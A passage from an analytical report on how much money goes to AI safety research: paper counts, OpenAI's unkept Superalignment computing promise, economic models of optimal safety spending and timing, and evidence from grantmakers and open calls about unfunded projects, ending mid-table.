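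The papers are also unevenly spread across topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328, and methods for training models to behave as intended for another 457. Only 34 concern scheming and deception, and 9 concern "control", the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Training a model to follow instructions better usually improves the product as well, so companies would pay for some of this research anyway. They have less commercial reason to study whether a future model might deceive its developers. The 8.3% is therefore a poor measure of how much work goes into the problems that philanthropists worry about most.

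Most of the growth in safety research has happened outside the organisations that philanthropists fund. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a clear connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search missed some connections, probably about a tenth of those to organisations, but most of the 954 papers still came from researchers whose salaries are not counted in any tally of safety grants. A ratio that compares only philanthropic safety funding with spending on AI development leaves those salaries out.

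| Safety | Development | Development per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| About $10 million, from Longterm Wiki | More than $100 billion | 10,000 |
| $600 million in identifiable grants, 2026 | $725 billion in capital spending | 1,200 |
| $1.85 billion in expected grants, 2026 | $725 billion in capital spending | 390 |
| $1.85 billion in expected grants, 2026 | $363 billion, if half is for research | 200 |
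| 373 safety staff at four AI companies | About 10,600 other staff | 28 |
| 999 safety papers at top conferences, 2026 | 10,980 other papers | 11 |

### Computing and OpenAI's 20% promise

Safety researchers inside AI companies need salaries and computing time, and they compete for computing time with colleagues who are building the next model. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

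The promise covered a fixed amount of computing, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 total, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI didn't keep even this promise. They said the team never received anything close to 20% and had to rely on the company's regular computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Quartz, citing reports, said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

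A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That would be well short of the promise even if it meant 5% a year. If OpenAI's total computing had doubled by the spring of 2024, 2% of it would equal only 4% of the old total. But the team existed for less than a year, so OpenAI could in principle have planned to provide most of the computing later. Because the company never defined the yearly amounts, outsiders could not have shown that it was behind schedule.

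The episode shows that a promise to devote a percentage of computing to safety is hard to enforce unless the company also states what total the percentage applies to, when it is due and which work counts. It provides little information about how much computing OpenAI or its competitors use for safety now.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to Longterm Wiki, prominent safety advocates have similarly recommended devoting at least 30% of computing resources to safety. Neither the wiki nor Gan, who cites the *Science* proposal, reports a calculation behind these figures.

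The bridge argument gives a reason to spend much more than 1%, but it doesn't establish whether the right share is a tenth, a third or a half. Russell goes further. In his view, it is a mistake to build a powerful system first and then ask a separate group to make it safe, which he compares to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by design. If he is right, a third of the budget spent on safety could still be wasted when the rest pays for systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

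The proposal also covers "ethical use", so a company could count work on privacy or unfair treatment of job applicants towards the one-third share. This work may be valuable, but most of it would fall outside the grants that Manifund counts.

Gan's model allows a rough estimate of how much capability research would slow if safety received a third of research computing. The model starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so safety receives about 9% of research computing. Raising that to a third without reducing the customers' share would increase safety's share of all computing from 5% to about 18% and cut capability research from 50% to about 37%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing, as in Gan's illustrative case, capability research would slow by about 14% at first. This is a small loss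 for more than three times as much safety computing, but it depends on the square-root assumption. If speed were proportional to computing, the loss would be about 27%.

A company could also take the computing from customers. Capability research would continue at the same pace, but customers would get less service now. Gan finds that the cheaper choice depends mainly on how much computing customers could use once the company no longer needed it for research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers is cheaper if they could eventually use more than 63.5% of the total. But cutting capability research is cheaper for a company that already uses more than about 64% of its computing for research. The company whose accounts show at least 73% used for something other than serving paying customers would be above that level if all of the 73% counted as research.

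Gan also estimates that early safety work at customers' expense could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. These results depend on assumed risks and an assumed benefit from safety research, so they aren't evidence that a real company would get the same reduction. But they suggest that the timing of safety work matters as well as its share of computing, because early findings can make every later model safer.

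A fixed share creates an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. Outsiders can often tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, but safety research is much harder to tell from capability research, and some projects are both. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. This exception matters because research on making models follow instructions seems to speed up capabilities.

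Newer proposals avoid a permanent quota. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, and a monthly limit on risk. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that governments act only when automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would cost less if the danger never arrives, but governments would have to recognise the threshold in time. Safety teams would also have to absorb a sudden increase in resources, which is difficult if too few people can supervise the work.

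### What a ratio can support

The ratio of the four companies' capital spending to AI safety funding cannot show that the safety field is funding constrained, because it would be the same whether funders had turned down a hundred excellent projects or had run out of projects to fund. If the companies doubled their capital spending next year and nothing else changed, the ratio would double, but rejected proposals would be no better than before.

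People who use the ratio can plausibly argue that more spending on AI increases the need for safety research, because it can bring more capable systems sooner, which leaves less time for the research and creates new problems to study. But the need doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the spending. Finding a way to detect deception in a model might cost about the same whether its developer spent $1 billion or $10 billion on training it.

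The ratio is better evidence about what society could afford, and *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* uses it this way. The letter, addressed partly to people who reject a pause in AI development and think catastrophe is unlikely, argues that even a chance of about 1% may justify more spending on safety. Three times the philanthropic money expected in 2026 would be about $5.6 billion, less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend on equipment and buildings. But the companies' money is not available to nonprofits that need grants, unless a government taxes it or the companies donate some of it.

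## Economic models of how much to spend, and when

To decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, economists put a money value on the possible loss, estimate how much each extra dollar would reduce its probability, and recommend spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. American agencies use this method to set health and safety rules. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments would spend much more on preventing catastrophes if they applied this method to them, even without giving special weight to distant generations.

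Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

### The opening calculation

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about $10 million.

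Jones multiplies this by a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and gets $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's income, since American GDP per head is about $85,000, but it would protect perhaps forty remaining years of life. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. This is the most they should pay to remove the entire risk, and the calculation doesn't address how much of the risk money can actually remove.

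Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. His 1% figure is below the median estimate of existential risk from AI in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question.

### Jones's model

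In the model, a typical household stands in for the whole country and divides its income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The household chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

where u(*c*) is the satisfaction it gets from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of its life, and β is a discount because that value comes later. At the best level of spending,

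u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is what the household loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is what it gains, which is the fall in the probability of extinction times the value of the life this protects. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, Jones can rewrite the condition as

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

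For diminishing returns, Jones's full model also assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each additional year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount could bring it below 0.5%.

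With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
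| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The household doesn't always spend more on safety when that spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the household spends less than in the baseline because safety is poor value for money. If it would remove 80%, the household also spends less, because a smaller sum removes most of that risk.

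Since nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. The fraction of that share removed by spending a year's GDP ranged from 0% to 99%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but optimal spending was still zero in 13% of the runs.

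For the United States alone, 1% to 8.1% of GDP is about $310 billion to $2.5 trillion a year. That is roughly 170 to 1,400 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026.

### When the best amount is zero

The household should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's quick test for this multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and what the household would pay to eliminate the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The product is 3 in the baseline, but it would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective.

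The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it. Engineers can count crashes before and after they install a road barrier, but nobody has observed the effect of spending a year's GDP, or even a hundredth of it, on AI safety. With the other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk and 15.8% of GDP if it removes half. In his slides for a *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noted that the costs of protection were well defined during Covid, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

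### Ten years of costs

Jones's baseline result also conflicts with his opening calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of its cost, so households should not pay for it.

The conflict appears to come from how the model counts time. Its formula for the risk includes ten years of spending, but its condition for the best level of spending counts only one year of the household's lost consumption. If all ten years of costs are counted, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount is zero. The risk would have to be 10% instead of 1% for the best amount to return to 15.8%; at a risk of 5%, it would be 8.3%. Well over half of the simulated runs would probably give a best amount of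 zero.

Lashkari does not mention this problem, and Jones was still citing an average of about 8% when Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school. People who accept the survey's 5% or 10% as the risk over the next decade can still get results close to Jones's. But Jones quotes those figures without giving a time frame, and a risk spread over a century would justify less spending now.

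A result from computer security also suggests a lower ceiling on spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, because the last of the vulnerability is the most expensive to remove. Jones's formula for diminishing returns implies the same ceiling. If the expected loss is $100,000 per person, the ceiling is $37,000 per person, or a little over 4% of GDP a year for ten years.

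A simpler case for more spending avoids this problem. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending another $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about 1 in 10 million, but he chose that baseline to describe the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, or $31 trillion. The next billion could pay for much better projects than the average billion of that total. Spending it is worthwhile if it would reduce the risk about three times as much as the baseline implies.

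### Objections to the value of life

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, uses US spending on asteroid defense to ask whether governments value human survival at $10 million per person. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to halve an annual risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy all or much of the country. Over ten years this lowers each American's risk of death by 12 in a million, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark for a risk ten years away. At that value, Jones's quick test gives 0.3 in the baseline, and the best amount to spend is zero even before any correction for ten years of costs.

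The asteroid figure reflects what governments spend, which may be too little. A 2023 Pew survey found that only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that this would be harder still with AI, where experts disagree about the probability. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since preventing extinction protects everyone. Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and Chevalier thinks finding a way to get governments to pay is a priority for research.

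Lashkari questions whether human extinction should be valued as the sum of eight billion deaths. It could be worse, because it also ends everything that future people would have done, or it could matter less to voters than Jones's sum implies. He also compares the totals with US spending on fighting climate change, which is about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. Jones's average would be at least six times as much.

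A philanthropist can reasonably expect a larger reduction in risk per dollar than a government does. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective giving opportunities, save a life for about $5,000. With $1 billion they could save 200,000 lives. To save as many expected lives among the world's eight billion people, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 25 in a million, about 85 times the reduction that would justify the same spending by the American government. Donors who care about future generations would accept a smaller reduction. Impatient_Longtermist, who wrote the post, replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use standard values and count American lives.

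Other economists have reached conclusions similar to Jones's. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is low. They conclude that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in safety research. But their planner is paying to eliminate the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee. To derive a research budget from their result, one would still need to know how much of the risk the research removes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

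### Whether to spend now or invest

Jones's household spends the same share of income every year, but a philanthropist with a fixed fortune also has to choose between spending it now and investing it to have more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. Each year the funder can buy safety research, buy influence over AI developers and governments, or leave the money invested. They assume the fortune initially grows by 20% a year, mostly because the movement has attracted new donors, and later by 8.5%.

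Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending over several years. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget produces 1.23 times as much new research, so spending $2 million in one year produces less than spending $1 million in each of two years. For influence, they assume a factor of 1.15. If their research figure is right, the expected increase in grants from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026 would produce only about 43% more new research, even if all the money went to research.

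Investment returns favour waiting, but money still unspent when AGI arrives has not helped prepare for it. Research keeps most of its value from year to year, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, for example because a company that listened to safety researchers may fall behind a rival. This favours buying influence shortly before it matters, but competition makes it more expensive over time, which favours buying it early.

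Saving everything for the final months would not work either. In one version of the model, the funder gets a warning six months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling the research budget in those six months would increase new research by less than 4%, because only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the access they need.

The best spending rate depends mainly on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. The table shows the average share of the fortune to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with a range where Cook and Corlouer state slightly different figures for the same case.

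| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The "hard" row varies most because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in the model. With a hard problem, a little preparation barely helps, more helps a lot, and eventually the gains level off. A funder with decades can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to get there with the money it already has.

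In 2022 funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend faster. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 12% to 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year. With a hard problem and a 2050 date, the gain was under 2%. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) later estimated that a funder that had expected AGI around 2040 and became convinced it was coming much sooner would gain 40% by changing its spending plan.

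These results depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook wrote of his estimates, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." When he allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, near the bottom of the original range. Among plans that change the rate once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which its authors consider its biggest weakness. This omission matters more as company and university researchers produce more of the field's papers.

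The model's assumption of steady growth failed within weeks of publication, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. More than half of the wealth it modeled was his. The risk of such losses is a reason to spend the money sooner.

Two of the model's main inputs have changed since then. In October 2022 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040. Growiec and Prettner give Metaculus's April 2026 median for transformative AI as 2032. That was six years away, and the model's shortest case is eight, so the first column of the table is now closest. Funders are also spending faster. Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for 2026 is about 5% of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to its main donors and their foundation. Much of that fortune is for other causes, so the rate for the part meant for AI must be higher. That rate could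 already be within the range Cook and Corlouer recommended, though perhaps not at the 25% to 35% they gave for an early arrival.

### Waiting for AI to do the work

Newer arguments about timing depend on whether AI systems will soon do safety research themselves. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that donors could achieve more with their money by waiting until they can pay for AI systems that fully replace human workers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that people may have lost much of their influence by then, and that giving now creates more opportunities to give over the next one to five years.

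Gan also supports early spending, because early findings make every later AI model safer and because customers lose less when computing is taken from them early, before the models have improved. But Gan's economic model is about an AI company's computing during an 18-month burst of progress. A philanthropist can't save computing for safety research unless a company is willing to provide it.

Some donors argue that money can buy things in 2026 that it will not be able to buy in 2028. Even if AI makes research labour cheap, funders would still need people who could choose the questions and recognise wrong answers. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for routine experiments than for training researchers or supporting new organisations, which take years to become useful.

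### Why society's budget is not this year's grant budget

Impatient_Longtermist concluded from Jones's paper that the United States alone should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world spent in 2024, taking that to be just over $100 million. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that global spending that year was $450 million to $750 million, so the gap was several times smaller even before funding grew.

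Even if Jones's 1% of GDP is right, AI safety organisations would not necessarily be able to use $310 billion this year. At $300,000 per researcher, the cost AI Impacts assumed in 2017, that sum would pay about a million people. The September 2025 count was 1,100 for the whole field. Jones's formula has no limit on how fast spending can grow, so under it a million researchers hired in January would reduce the risk as much as a million hired and trained over ten years.

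Cook and Corlouer's estimate of diminishing returns gives a less extreme but still poor result. If it is right, spending 170 times the 2026 total would yield less than five times as much new research. Even this could be too optimistic, because they chose the estimate for much smaller changes in spending. They also warn that funders lack the capacity to vet proposals and that the field has too few large projects with high returns.

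A second reason is that much of the spending in Jones's model would never pass through a grantmaker. His comparison with Covid counts the output people gave up by staying at home, most of which never came out of a research budget. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically. If he is right, society might have to give up several per cent of GDP through slower growth while safety researchers receive little more than they do now. Governments could also spend large sums on security for data centres or defences against engineered viruses, which would reduce the risk without funding AI safety organisations.

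Grants can also change what companies spend. If a nonprofit publishes a method that makes chatbots more reliable, an AI company may cut back its own work on the problem and spend the savings on making its models more capable. The forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that any estimate of the value of commercially useful safety work, or of funding for it, has to account for such reactions. These reactions matter less for research on catastrophic risks that companies have little commercial reason to study.

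Conversely, a funder that has run out of good proposals this year may still be spending too little over ten years. Cook and Corlouer think that grants to start projects and build capacity could make returns diminish more slowly in later years. The speed of this effect matters a great deal if AGI could arrive by 2032, because a supervisor who still needs five years of experience would be ready only a year before then.

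## Funders' records and open calls: what the next dollar would buy

Grantmakers see the projects that go unfunded as well as those that get funded, so their records are better evidence about the next dollar than any economic model. The nearest thing to an experiment is the recent growth in grants from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Jake Mendel, one of the team's grantmakers, reported that it made $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. The team had also tripled its staff in a year, and by November 2025 it had three people investigating grants. Mendel wrote that the team thought its impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", both for the best grants and for the marginal ones.

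### What the growth implies about 2024

A larger budget would normally have to go to weaker projects. Cook and Corlouer estimated diminishing returns for the whole field. If their estimate applied to this team, 3.5 times as much money would have produced only about 1.45 times as much research, or nearly 60% less per dollar. If Mendel is right that impact per dollar held steady, the team was probably missing about $100 million worth of projects in 2024 that were as good as the ones it chose.

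Another explanation is that the projects got better. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argued in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that technical research has become more valuable because newer AI models let researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour that used to be speculative. Some 2025 projects might not have been possible, or worth much, a year earlier.

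But Berger also thought that the rate of spending in 2024 "was too slow". He put that year's total at roughly $50 million, $10 million more than Mendel's figure, and neither explains the difference. He gave two main reasons. The organisation struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and its search for an experienced outsider to run the technical grants failed. Disappointing results from earlier grants had also made it slow to notice that the research was becoming more useful. Nobody on the staff was clearly responsible for information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models, although the organisation had recognised its importance early.

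By Coefficient Giving's own account, AI safety was underfunded in 2024 even though Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, could have spent more. Lack of money was not among its reasons for spending less. Giving it another $10 million for technical research that year would therefore probably have achieved little, though a donor who could find projects without its help might have achieved a lot.

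The staffing figures are what one would expect if staff time had limited grantmaking. The team and its grants both roughly tripled, so the amount per person hardly changed. In 2025 the three investigators handled an average of about $47 million each. This isn't proof that staff time was the limit, because managers who had decided to spend more would have hired more people anyway.

### A funder's opinion of its own grants

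Mendel's claim about impact is weak evidence. The people who chose the grants also judged them, and he reported their opinion in a post meant to attract job applicants. It was also too early to tell, because the team expects a typical project to take six months to two years, and few of the 2025 projects could have produced final results by November.

His main example has a similar weakness. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 for an experiment's computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should. The company got into the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group. The founders say they probably would not have aimed so high without the grant, which is good evidence that it changed what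 they did. But the valuation shows only that investors expect a profit, and a profitable company doesn't necessarily reduce the risk from AI.

Some outsiders reject the team's standards. A commenter under Mendel's post, who had discussed this with Coefficient Giving on three calls, thought that most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He thought they therefore seldom funded the work that people who do understand those problems consider most useful. If he is right, impact per dollar may have stayed constant but low.

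Berger's admission is more convincing than Mendel's claim because it reflects badly on his own organisation. Outside researchers could run a stronger test by scoring a random sample of grants from both years once the results are in, without knowing which year each grant came from.

### Larger and faster grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown even faster since then. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its combined total for technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This time it made no claim about how impact per dollar had changed.

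Much of the new money goes to existing grantees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what the same funder gave it over the previous four. Grantmakers also encourage organisations to ask for more computing time and higher salaries. More computing time lets the same researchers run larger experiments. Higher salaries are useful if they attract people from AI companies or other fields, but achieve much less if they mostly move researchers from one safety group to another.

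Decisions have become quicker too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. This saves time for grantmakers and applicants, but fewer people check each decision while the sums are growing. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argued for more care, citing the funder's earlier grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight.

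### Ready projects and projects that grantmakers create

Shortly before the team's 2025 open call, Peter Favaloro, who was setting the team up, gave an account that seems to conflict with Mendel's. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the technical grants. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised to find so few "excellent, shovel-ready" ones.

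Both men can be right, because Favaloro was describing projects that were ready to start, and Mendel spends most of his time getting people to propose new ones. He writes calls for proposals, suggests research topics to promising people and encourages applicants to make more ambitious plans. Before Mendel met Gross, a count of ready projects would have included a request for $10,000 but not the company that followed. The next dollar might therefore have bought little on its own in 2024, even if a dollar combined with a grantmaker's time could buy much more.

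A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in 2026 recalls that the team regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or kept them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Muehlhauser says his staff can't recheck every organisation's needs every few months. A group that outgrows its last grant may therefore have to wait, even if everyone agrees that it does good work.

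By one rough estimate from March 2026, the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if managers and advisers are included. The estimate took its author about 20 minutes, and he had little confidence in it. If it is right and funders give $1.85 billion in 2026, each full-time investigator will direct an average of $31 million to $62 million.

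Those averages don't prove that there are too few investigators, because one person can renew a $70 million grant in the time another spends on several small ones. It would be more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of capable people who would start work on AI safety if offered money, but nobody seems to have counted those people.

### Money from other donors

What the next dollar buys also depends on who gives it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. One reason is that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations.

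*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from around the start of 2025, estimated that the funding bar for such organisations in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as Good Ventures' bar. If it is twice as high, projects that just miss it are almost twice as good as the weakest ones Good Ventures funds.

Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it published its range, and the forum post gives one person's estimate. Other funders have also grown since, which should have narrowed the gap. But the two ranges overlap, and both are consistent with Muehlhauser's remark that money from other donors is scarcer. According to the forum post, Coefficient Giving can also easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, because it is large and short of staff.

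### Open calls

In an open call, a funder announces what it wants to support and anyone can apply. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, partly to measure demand for funding.

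Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the results of this experiment. The technical team's $140 million for 2025 is far more than the $40 million it had planned for the call, which suggests the applications met expectations. But the larger sum also covers grants outside the call, so it doesn't measure how many applicants were worth funding.

The best figures come from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about 7.5% of the total. The programme had just over £15 million when it opened in July 2025, and later contributions raised this to £27 million.

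OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million increase. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would let the programme fund more "already-vetted, high-quality projects" in that round. This is unusually direct evidence of a funding constraint, because it means reviewers had found good projects that the existing budget could not cover. At an average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's gift would pay for about 12 more projects, and the whole increase would pay for about 27.

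These numbers are rough. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the programme also provides computing and mentoring. OpenAI also had an interest in describing its own donation as useful, but the claim is easier to check than most because the institute knows which projects it would have dropped without the money.

Another 41 applicants reached the shortlist but received nothing. Funding them at the same average would have cost about £18 million. The institute has not said whether it ran out of money or the expert reviewers found flaws in their plans. It announced another round for summer 2026, but later wrote on its page on *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

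The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist provide even less information. *How to apply* set the deadline for 10 September 2025 and the first decisions for 17 September, a week later. If staff kept to that timetable, they had to get through about 160 applications per working day. At that speed, reviewers could remove proposals that were ineligible or off the subject, but they could easily miss a good idea that was unusual or badly explained.

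Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million in its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, with applications due in May and decisions in the summer. If the foundation gives $20 million to AI safety in 2026, as Manifund estimates, that would cover only four grants of the maximum size. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a joint call, also managed by Schmidt Sciences, for research on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Those grants go up to $1 million, with decisions due in the autumn. Application numbers for the two calls do not appear to be public. The joint call also limits overheads to 10% of costs for projects that Schmidt Sciences funds, which may deter some universities regardless of the grant size.

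By one forum reader's count, the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 AI safety grants in 2022, with a median of $19,000, while Open Philanthropy made 53, with a median of $239,000. When *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued in 2023 that a lack of money had become the main limit on alignment grants, a reader replied that people at Open Philanthropy blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers. Both could be true, since the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and Open Philanthropy was short of staff, and either shortage could leave a researcher who needed $19,000 without a grant.

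The Long-Term Future Fund also published anonymised descriptions of applications that it had narrowly rejected. These are the most direct evidence from any of the funders about the quality of rejected work, although the fund picked the examples itself and relied on public donations. The fund closed in August 2026, so the shortage they describe may no longer exist in the same form.

| Call or fund | Money | Applications | Awards | Evidence about rejected work |
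|---|---|---|---|---|
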